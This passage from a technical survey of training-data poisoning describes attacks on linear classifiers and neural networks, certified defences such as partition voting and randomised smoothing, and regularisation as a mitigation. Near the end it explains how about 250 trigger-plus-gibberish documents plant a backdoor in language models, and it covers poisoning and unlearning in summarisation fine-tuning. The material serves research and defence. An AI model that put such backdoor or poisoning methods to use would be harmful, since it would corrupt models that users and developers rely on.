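The differences between data sets remain even without a filter. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the best attacks on undefended linear SVMs with 3 percent poison and recorded the highest error for each data set. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points for the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9, by about 9 points for dogs and fish, and by more than 30 points for Enron. The attacks mostly did similar damage on the same data, so the error depended more on the data set than on the attack.

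Four attacks could give similar results because all four are weak, so Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack for one-dimensional, normally distributed classes and derived an upper bound on the damage for more general data. Linear learners resist poisoning when the two classes are far apart, each class has little spread, and the region where the attacker may place points is small. For data with many features, the relevant distance, spread and region size are those along the direction that the classifier uses.

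A simple case shows how distance and region size interact. Suppose half the clean points lie at 1 with label +1 and half at −1 with label −1, and the attacker adds a share ε of points at c with label −1. With hinge loss and no regulariser or bias, each clean point pulls the weight w upwards with strength 1, and each poison point pulls it downwards with strength c. The model's predictions reverse only if εc exceeds 1. With 3 percent poison, c has to exceed 33, so a filter or a natural limit on the features that keeps c below 33 stops the attack. If the classes lay at ±2, c would have to exceed 67.

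Widely spread data helps the attacker because more honest points lie near the boundary, where a small shift in the boundary misclassifies them. But a low error on clean data doesn't imply resistance. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3 percent of Enron emails nearest the boundary, attacks still raised the error by more than 30 percentage points. The error on the Adult census data started much higher, but the attacks had little effect on it.

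These results suggest that a defender can make an attack harder by using features that separate the classes better, or by using sanitisation to shrink the allowed region. Filters may have reduced the damage on Enron in this second way. The attacks by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang raised the error there by 21 points with filters in place, compared with more than 30 points in an experiment without a filter, although the two experiments are not directly comparable.

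### Inspecting the most influential points

Influence functions can help a defender decide which training points a person should check. Koh and Liang tested this in 2017 on Enron emails by flipping 10 percent of the training labels at random. They estimated how much the loss on each email would change if the learner trained without it, which requires no clean test set. They then simulated a person who checked the emails with the largest estimates and corrected any wrong labels. This recovered accuracy with fewer checks than picking emails by their training loss, which beat picking them at random.

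For logistic regression, this self-influence is proportional to

(1 − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x

where p is again the probability of the point's label. Badly fitted points and points with unusual inputs therefore rank highest. Squared loss gives a similar formula, with the size of the miss in place of 1 − p. In the toy example, the poison point at x = 3 has a self-influence of 0.42 and each clean point has 0.10, so a defender who ranks by influence checks the poison first, whereas ranking by loss puts it last.

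Deliberate poison, unlike random label errors, can evade this ranking through repetition. If the attacker adds three copies of the same poison point, w falls to −7/30 and the model fits the copies better. Each copy then has a self-influence of 0.03, against 0.05 for each clean point, so the ranking puts the clean points first. The concentrated attacks by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang use many such copies.

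Outlier filters are poorly suited to Beta Poisoning, which puts its points in the densest part of the attacked class, but a defender can look for the clusters these points form. Gulciftci and Gursoy tested two distance rules that caught every poison point, along with two other defences. One looks for a tight cluster near the centre of the opposite class. The other compares a point's nearest neighbours with a group twice as large. A poison point's closest neighbours are other poison points, and the next closest are honest points with the opposite label. This neighbour comparison did worst, mostly because it also flagged clean points, and removing those would reduce the honest training data.

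Defenders can also use influence to guide inspection of a language model's training data. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) look for poisoned document-summary pairs in the data used to fine-tune summarisation models. They use an approximate influence function to select the pairs with the most effect on 1,000 clean documents, then check the selected summaries for suspicious content, such as toxicity or claims that contradict the document. They then take gradient steps that raise the loss on the suspected pairs, which partly undoes what the model learned from them.

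Between 85 and 92 percent of the flagged pairs were poisoned, and the models recovered 85 percent of their original behaviour on average. Recovery fell to between 78 and 82 percent against attackers who adapted, for instance by keeping the influence of their examples moderate. The defence lowered ROUGE, a score for word overlap with reference summaries, by less than 0.6 percent. The researchers suggest that a defender without clean documents could treat low-influence examples as clean. That would be risky against an attacker who deliberately keeps influence low.

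### Separate partitions and a vote

Filters and inspection depend on what the poison looks like. A certificate avoids this by bounding the effect of any set of poison points. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and combine their predictions by vote. A hash function assigns each point to a part using only the point itself, so adding or removing a point changes one part and at most one vote.

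Suppose that seven of ten classifiers vote "cat" and three vote "dog". The attacker must change two votes to produce a tie and three to make "dog" win. If ties go to "cat", no two added points can change the result. In general, the certified number of added points is about half the winner's lead over the runner-up. The guarantee holds for any learner with a deterministic training procedure, convex or not.

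Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Splitting the training data into more partitions allows more votes, but each classifier then learns from fewer examples. With 50 partitions, the CIFAR-10 ensemble classified about 70 percent of clean images correctly, whereas ordinary networks trained on all the data exceed 90 percent. On MNIST, each classifier can learn from as few as 20 images, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93 percent with 3,000 partitions.

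The loss is smaller if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then learn features from all the images without using any labels, and divide only the labels among the classifiers. In this setting, Levine and Feizi certified at least half the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 label flips.

Later methods divide the training data differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers and obtains stronger guarantees. Bagging trains each classifier on a random subset, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that bagging's guarantees are only probabilistic.

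There may be little room for a method fundamentally better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a test input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poison points. With N = 50,000 and n = 50, that would be around 1,000. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor. In practice, nobody knows n, and defenders don't have the most data-efficient learner.

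### Random label noise

Randomised smoothing is another way to certify predictions against label flips. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) consider what would happen if the defender repeatedly flipped each training label at random with probability q and trained a classifier on the result. The smoothed prediction is the class that these classifiers would predict most often. A few flips by an attacker change the distribution of noisy labels only slightly, so they cannot overturn a large majority.

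Let p be an upper bound on the probability that a noisy classifier chooses the other class. The prediction is then safe against r flips as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))]

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.001, this certifies 8 flips. Raising q to 0.45 would certify 137 flips at the same p, but p will usually rise because nearly half the labels are now wrong. With q = 0.45 and p = 0.1, it certifies 25. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for a given majority, but it makes a large majority harder to get and lowers clean accuracy when the data are limited.

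With a linear least-squares model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so the defender can get p from a standard probability bound instead of training thousands of classifiers. The method's main restriction is that this shortcut does not apply to networks in which every layer is trained.

### Exact certificates from the KKT conditions

Voting and smoothing treat each classifier as a black box, so their guarantees can fall far short of the classifier's true robustness. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) computes the worst possible set of label flips for a kernel SVM. Like Mei and Zhu, it replaces the learner's training with its KKT conditions, but it solves the resulting problem exactly instead of following a gradient.

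The KKT conditions contain two kinds of products that a linear solver cannot handle. In the first kind, a label multiplies a dual variable. Since the label is −1 or +1 and the dual variable α lies between 0 and C, the product is z = αy, and these linear inequalities fix its value exactly:

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α

The constraints force z = α when y = 1 and z = −α when y = −1. The second kind of product, a multiplier times α or C − α, must equal zero. Sabanayagam and colleagues use 0/1 variables to record which factor is zero. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A prediction is certified if no permitted set of label flips changes the sign of the SVM's output for that test point. The certificate is exact because the solver finds such a set whenever one exists.

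The neural tangent kernel links SVMs to neural networks. It measures how similarly small changes in the parameters affect a network's outputs for two inputs, averaged over random initial parameters. An infinitely wide network trained with hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer behaves like an SVM with this kernel. For a network of finite width w, the outputs differ from the SVM's by order (log w)/√w with high probability, so the certificate is only approximate. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch et al., 2024) had used the same link for altered features, with a certificate that is not exact.

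Sabanayagam and colleagues tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They measured certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are both correct and certified, on a citation graph with two classes and 20 labelled papers. Against an attacker who could flip one label, certified accuracy was 79 percent for the best architecture, 53 percent for another and 23 percent for a network that ignored the citations. When the attacker could flip four labels, the researchers could not certify any predictions.

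These figures apply when the attacker can choose different flips for each test paper. An attacker who wants to cause general damage must choose one set of flips for all of them. Under that restriction, more than 40 percent of the predictions stayed unchanged after four flips for every graph network shown. The certified share also levelled off on several data sets as the number of flips rose, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain why.

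The certificate does not reduce clean accuracy, because it analyses an ordinary SVM or wide network without changing it. Its main drawback is the computation required. With m labelled points, the program has 3m binary variables, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially, which limits the method to a few hundred labels.

### Certificates for larger data sets

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoid the integer program by making C small. If C times the largest row sum of absolute kernel values is at most 1, every dual variable equals C, whatever the labels. All training points then have the same weight, and the SVM's output has the same sign as

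Σᵢ yᵢK(xᵢ, x)

The worst attack is now easy to find. The attacker flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one at a time, until the sum of the contributions changes sign. If the contributions are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, their sum is 7. Flipping the largest reduces the sum to 1, and flipping one of the 2s as well reduces it to −3, so changing this prediction takes two flips.

A small C limits how closely the learner can fit individual points, which can lower clean accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy stayed competitive in their tests. The images had first passed through a feature extractor trained without labels, so the result assumes that the attacker cannot alter the images. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some correct predictions against 1,000 label flips, or 2 percent of the training labels, while Levine and Feizi's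 ensemble certified none beyond 500.

The same calculation improves the certificate for voting. Levine and Feizi have to assume that one flipped label can change a classifier's vote. If changing each "cat" vote in the earlier example actually takes 20 flips, making "dog" win takes 60, so the ensemble withstands 59 flips instead of two. Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve a knapsack problem to find the fewest flips that would change enough votes.

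With this better certificate, using fewer partitions can help. For strongly regularised kernel regression on CIFAR-10, the median correct prediction withstood 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the numbers were 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, more partitions helped. These medians cover only test images that the ensemble classifies correctly, so they do not reflect any loss of clean accuracy. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

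### The best any learner can do against a targeted attack

The certificates apply to particular learners. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies how well the best possible learner can do when an attacker sees the training set and the test point, then changes a fraction η of the training examples.

The answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class of models, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a bias, d is the number of features plus one. Hanneke and co-authors proved in 2022 that if some model in the class makes no errors on clean data, the best achievable error is proportional to dη. In the more realistic case where every model makes some errors, Chornomaz and colleagues showed that the best achievable error exceeds that of the best model in the class by √(dη), up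 to constant and logarithmic factors.

A coin-tossing example shows where the square root comes from. The learner sees n tosses of a coin of unknown bias and has to guess the next one. The attacker knows how that next toss will land and can alter a fraction η of the tosses the learner sees. If the coin is nearly fair, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √n, so an attacker who can alter a small multiple of √n tosses can reverse the majority. A learner that always guesses the majority will then be wrong almost every time, although random guessing would be right half the time. Hanneke and co-authors showed that every deterministic learner has this weakness.

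A randomised learner can raise its probability of guessing heads gradually, from 0 to 1, as the share of heads goes from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. An attacker who alters a fraction η of the tosses then changes that probability by only about √η. On clean data, the learner sometimes guesses the less likely side of a slightly biased coin, which adds an error of at most about √η. A steeper rise would reduce this error but let the attacker change the probability more, and a gentler rise would do the reverse.

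With d coins, only about one toss in d concerns the coin the learner must guess. The attacker can put all the poison into those tosses and alter a fraction dη of them, which gives an excess error of about √(dη), ignoring constants. With 1 percent poison, the bound allows an excess error of about 10 percentage points when d = 1 and about 32 when d = 10, and it no longer rules out complete failure when d = 100.

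This is a worst-case result, like that of Kearns and Li, and real data may be much easier to defend. The learner that achieves the rate chooses a model at random, and a model's probability of being chosen falls exponentially as its training loss rises. Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that a suitably designed learner keeps its guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance. Collecting more data does not remove the limit, because for every learner there is a fixed data distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

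## What do the attacks assume about the learner, and what happens when it is false?

An attack needs to work against only one learner, but that learner must behave as the attacker's formulas describe. The four founding attacks all differentiate a trained model with respect to its training data, and each relies on several assumptions about how the model is trained.

| Assumption | SVMs (2012) | Mei and Zhu (2015) | Recommenders (2016) | Koh and Liang (2017) |
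|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the algorithm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacker knows the training data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training problem is convex | yes | yes | only with the nuclear norm | yes, for the top layer alone |
| Learner reaches the optimum | yes | yes | a stationary point is enough | yes |
| Settings such as C or λ stay fixed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacker controls the labels | yes, chosen in advance | only the responses in regression | yes, the ratings | no, the labels stay as they were |
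| Features vary continuously | yes | yes | ratings do, the choice of items does not | yes, in steps finer than an image file can store |

Some of these assumptions are still standard. The attack in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, from late 2026, takes the poison labels and the strength of the regulariser as given.

### Poison made for a different learner

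When an attacker builds poison on a surrogate, its effect on the real model depends on how well the two models' gradients agree. Let g be the gradient of the real model's validation loss with respect to the position of a poison point, and let ĝ be the same gradient for the surrogate. An attacker who may move the point a short distance ε moves it along ĝ. To a first approximation, this raises the real model's loss by

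ε‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between g and ĝ. With full knowledge the rise would be ε‖g‖, so a surrogate whose gradient is 60 degrees off achieves half of it.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this rule for evasion and extended it to poisoning. They tested it on handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 training images and up to 125 poison images. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each classifier, for example SVMs with C = 100 and C = 0.01.

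The weakly regularised version was the easier target because its gradient g is larger. In an SVM, for instance, the gradient contains the poison point's dual variable, which can be as large as C. This comparison is valid only between versions of the same algorithm, so a larger gradient in an SVM than in a neural network does not mean the SVM is more vulnerable.

Regularisation also affects how good a surrogate is. For evasion, strongly regularised surrogates usually work best, because their loss surfaces are smooth and change little from one training sample to another. For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues found that the best surrogates were generally those regularised about as strongly as the target. An attacker therefore gains from learning how the victim regularises, even without seeing the data. The exceptions were strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer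 better to linear classifiers. In a second test, with 300 face photographs for training, weakly and strongly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly.

In some cases, poison built on a surrogate model did more damage than a white-box attack on the same target. A smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better local maximum. A white-box gradient attack therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the damage, although Demontis and colleagues describe white-box tests as giving empirical upper bounds.

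Random forests resisted the transferred poison fairly well, and so did neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible learners can fit a few odd points without changing their predictions elsewhere. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) had reported a similar pattern on spam and ransomware data. Poison built on one linear classifier worked almost as well on another, but noticeably less well on a small neural network. Poison built on the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

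### Settings that respond to the poison

People who train a model usually choose its regularisation strength by trying several values on held-out data. If poison changes which value does best, an attack computed for a fixed value misjudges the outcome. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, therefore made the choice of λ part of the problem:

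minimise over λ, maximise over the poison: validation loss of θ̂, where θ̂ minimises the training loss with penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The learner has a small trusted validation set that contains no poison, and the attacker can see it. The implicit gradient covers λ as well as the poison. The gradient of the training objective contains the term λθ, so

∂θ/∂λ = −H⁻¹θ

In each round, the poison points move in the direction that raises the validation loss, and λ moves in the direction that lowers it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues estimated both gradients by differentiating through a limited number of training steps.

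The experiments tested logistic regression on three two-class problems: handwritten 0s and 8s, T-shirts and pullovers, and dogs and fish. Each problem had 512 training points and 171 trusted points, and the attacker replaced up to 85 of the training points, or 16.6 percent. The results followed the same pattern on all three problems.

| Regularisation | Error without poison | Effect of more poison |
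|---|---|---|
| Very weak | low | error rises sharply |
| Tuned once, on clean data | low | error rises sharply |
| Very strong | clearly higher | error rises only slightly |
| Re-tuned on trusted data | low | error rises much less, then levels off |

The learned λ increased with the amount of poison. An earlier version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), also attacked a neural network with 266,433 parameters on the dog and fish features. With weak regularisation, the network's error reached 12 percent when 16.6 percent of the training data were poison. When each layer had its own re-tuned penalty, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once poison made up about 10 percent of the data.

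For squared loss, a stronger penalty helps because it shrinks the weights most in directions where the data vary little, and poison does much of its damage in directions where the clean data vary little. The penalty therefore suppresses the poison's effect more than the signal in the clean data. Along each principal direction of the data, it multiplies the fitted weight by h/(h + λ), where h is the curvature the data supply in that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with h = 1,000 keeps 99 percent of its weight and one with h = 1 keeps 9 percent. An attacker can offset some of this by placing poison further out, since distant points add curvature of their own. In the one-feature example from the introduction, no value of λ could restore the correct sign because the learner had no other direction to rely on.

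The defence depends on the trusted data. If the learner instead uses cross-validation on the poisoned training set, every held-out part can contain poison, so a setting that fits the poison well gets a good validation score. In the 2021 experiments, the trusted set was a third as large as the training set. A learner with that much clean data could train on it, but the comparison leaves this option out.

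Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, used a relatively smaller trusted set, 500 or 1,000 points against 5,000 for training, and replaced up to 35 percent of the training data. Re-tuning still helped, with both the squared penalty and LASSO's absolute-value penalty. More trusted data did not always help the learner, because the attacker also used it to optimise the poison. The re-tuned learner did better with a smaller trusted set on digits and clothing, but with a larger one on colour photographs.

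The 2023 experiments also measured which features had the largest weights before and after the attack. Poisoning made this selection less consistent, while regularisation made it more consistent. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that Xiao and co-authors' 2015 attack on feature selection, which kept the regularisation fixed, gave an overly pessimistic picture.

That criticism is fair for a learner with trusted data, but the new results may be too optimistic about the re-tuned learner. The search for poison and λ together can end at a poor solution, so a better attack might do more damage. Stronger regularisation may also make other defences less effective. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that it seemed to weaken outlier filters in some of the experiments by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang.

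### Learners that stop early

The implicit gradient describes how the optimum moves, but many learners stop before they reach the optimum. In the squared-loss example with the attack point at c = 3, a learner that starts at w = 0 and takes three gradient steps of size 0.05 reaches w = −0.078, close to the optimum of −0.083. At this w, the implicit formula gives dw/dc = −0.044. But if the attacker moves the attack point slightly and the learner repeats the three steps, w changes at a rate of −0.051.

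The remedy is to differentiate the training steps, as Tang and colleagues later did for recommenders. Their update carries forward a matrix with a row for every model parameter and a column for every number the attacker can adjust. In the 2023 experiments on regularisation, the attacker adjusted 350 images at once, or 274,400 pixel values. For a network with 25,393 parameters, the matrix would have about seven billion entries.

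Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid the matrix by working backwards. They start with v, the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters, and a running total s = 0. Then, for each training step from the last to the first, they update

s ← s − η(∂G/∂x)ᵀv

v ← (I − ηH)v

where η is the step size and G is the gradient of the training loss. At the end, s is the slope of the validation loss with respect to the poison point x. Each update needs only products of a matrix and a vector.

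Like Tang and colleagues' method, this calculation needs the parameters from every training step. Back-gradient optimisation, which gives the paper its title, recomputes them by running the training in reverse. As printed, each reverse step adds back the gradient at the later position, because the earlier position is not yet known, so the reversed path is only approximate. This hardly matters when the steps are small, but in the toy example they are large, and the reversed path passes through −0.075 and −0.070 instead of −0.070 and −0.050. The 2023 work on regularisation stores the parameters instead of recomputing them.

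Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the attack with 100 training examples and up to 20 poison points. When poison made up 15 percent of the training data, error rose to as much as 30 percent for two linear spam filters and 25 percent for a network with ten hidden units. In ransomware detection, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

They also extended poisoning to problems with more than two classes, where the attacker can aim for particular mistakes. In a logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 images of all ten digits, less than 6 percent poison almost doubled the overall error. A second attack tried to make the classifier read 8s as 3s. With less than 4 percent poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20 to 50 percent, while the error on 3s rose only slightly.

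### Networks in which every layer learns

The same method did little against a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6, then added ten poison images, which raised the error slightly but not significantly. In the same setting, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2 to 4.3 percent, while ten random label flips raised it to 2.1 percent. Poison images built for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those built for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did.

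Ten images are less than 1 percent of the data, so this test gives little evidence about larger budgets. In the 2023 experiments, with up to 35 percent poison, the error of unregularised networks with two hidden layers rose substantially, and regularisation made a bigger difference than it did for logistic regression. The learner's penalties at first rose fastest in the later layers, which suggests that the attack mainly affects those layers until it becomes very strong.

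Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treated poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and accounts for the learner's response. Their method optimises tens of thousands of poison points together, whereas most earlier attacks built them one at a time. This made the attacks stronger, but a year later they still described existing indiscriminate attacks as relatively ineffective against modern architectures.

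Their 2023 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, gives one reason. Some target parameters are out of reach unless the attacker has enough poison, wherever the poison lies. The argument is short for logistic regression. If training is to end at w*, the gradients of the clean and poison data must cancel there. Let G(w*) be the gradient of the clean training objective, including its regulariser, and let tₖ = yₖ w*·xₖ for poison point k. Taking the dot product of the optimality condition with w* gives

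w*·G(w*) = Σₖ tₖ/(1 + exp(tₖ))

Each term on the right is at most 0.278, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. The target model already fits a point with a larger t, so that point contributes little. The attacker therefore needs at least w*·G(w*)/0.278 poison points.

For the two clean points of the toy data with λ = 1, a target of w* = −1/3 gives w*·G(w*) = 0.50 and a lower bound of 1.8 poisoning points. A single point cannot produce this model, because the lowest w it can reach is about −0.21. Two points at x = 2.44 with label −1 produce the target exactly. This bound complements the one by Suya and colleagues, which they could not compute for logistic regression.

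The same argument applies to the last layer of a neural network, because that layer is a linear classifier of the features from the earlier layers. With more than two classes, the constant is larger. Meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient, since the attacker must also find real images whose features produce the required gradients. Lu and colleagues tested the bound with an attack that first picks damaging parameters and then searches for poison whose gradient cancels that of the clean data. The attack came close to its target parameters only when the share of poison exceeded the predicted threshold.

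### From feature vectors to real files

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues left open the problem of turning an optimised list of features back into a real object. This problem does not arise with images, and Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning only on images, though their evasion tests also included Android apps.

The spam data that Muñoz-González and colleagues used have 54 features, each recording whether a particular word occurs in an email. A gradient step can change a 0 to 0.3, but an email either contains a word or does not. The attacker can round the values and write an email with the resulting words, though the rounded point may do less damage than the unrounded one.

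Program files restrict the attacker more. The ransomware data record 400 features of a program's behaviour, such as the system functions it calls and the changes it makes to files. An attacker can often add an action, such as a harmless call, without affecting what the program does, but removing one may break it. Demontis and colleagues therefore let the attacker add features but not remove them in their evasion tests on Android apps.

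A poison file must get the label the attacker intends, but it need not work, whereas a file used for evasion must still do its malicious job. The gradient formulas treat the label as something the attacker can choose freely. In the Android collection, however, an app counts as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flag it. To get an app with malware-like features into the training set as harmless, the attacker must ensure that no more than four scanners flag it. Changing the features to achieve this may also undo the changes that made the app useful as poison.

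Attackers have even less control over labels when the training data comes from honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable machines that researchers use to collect malware. An attacker can choose what a honeypot catches, but the sample will normally enter the training set labelled as malware.

### A share of the data or a number of documents

Most of the experiments on classifiers give the amount of poison as a percentage, which makes sense when the clean data pull the learner away from the attacker's target. The bound for logistic regression shows why. If the toy data contained 100 copies of each clean point and λ were 100 times as large, G(w*) would also be 100 times as large, and reaching w* = −1/3 would take at least 180 poison points instead of two.

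In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a case in which the percentage of poisoned training data hardly mattered. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poison document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

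About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Poisoning fine-tuning data produced the same pattern.

This attack creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the clean data hardly oppose what the poison teaches about it. Logistic regression without a bias shows the effect. Suppose one feature records whether the trigger is present, and no clean example has it. If the attacker adds m examples that contain only the trigger, all labelled +1, its weight v satisfies

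m/(1 + exp(v)) = λv

The number of clean examples does not appear in this equation. With λ = 1, adding 63 examples gives the trigger a weight of about 3, whether the learner has a thousand clean examples or a billion, provided λ does not grow with the data. A fake rating had a similar effect in matrix factorisation when the honest raters' vectors were at right angles to the fake user's. A language model is far more complicated, so the equation makes the result less surprising but does not prove that it will hold for larger models.

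The finding therefore doesn't contradict the percentages in the classical experiments. An attacker who wanted the model to produce gibberish for ordinary prompts would have to overcome all the clean text, as an indiscriminate attack on a classifier does. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged and does harm only when someone enters the trigger.

The language-model attack also needed few of the assumptions in the table. The researchers wrote the poison documents from a simple template, without gradients, a surrogate or a model trained to its optimum. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data and past any filters. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The researchers left open whether a near-constant number of documents would be enough to teach more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, or to poison models larger than 13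 billion parameters.
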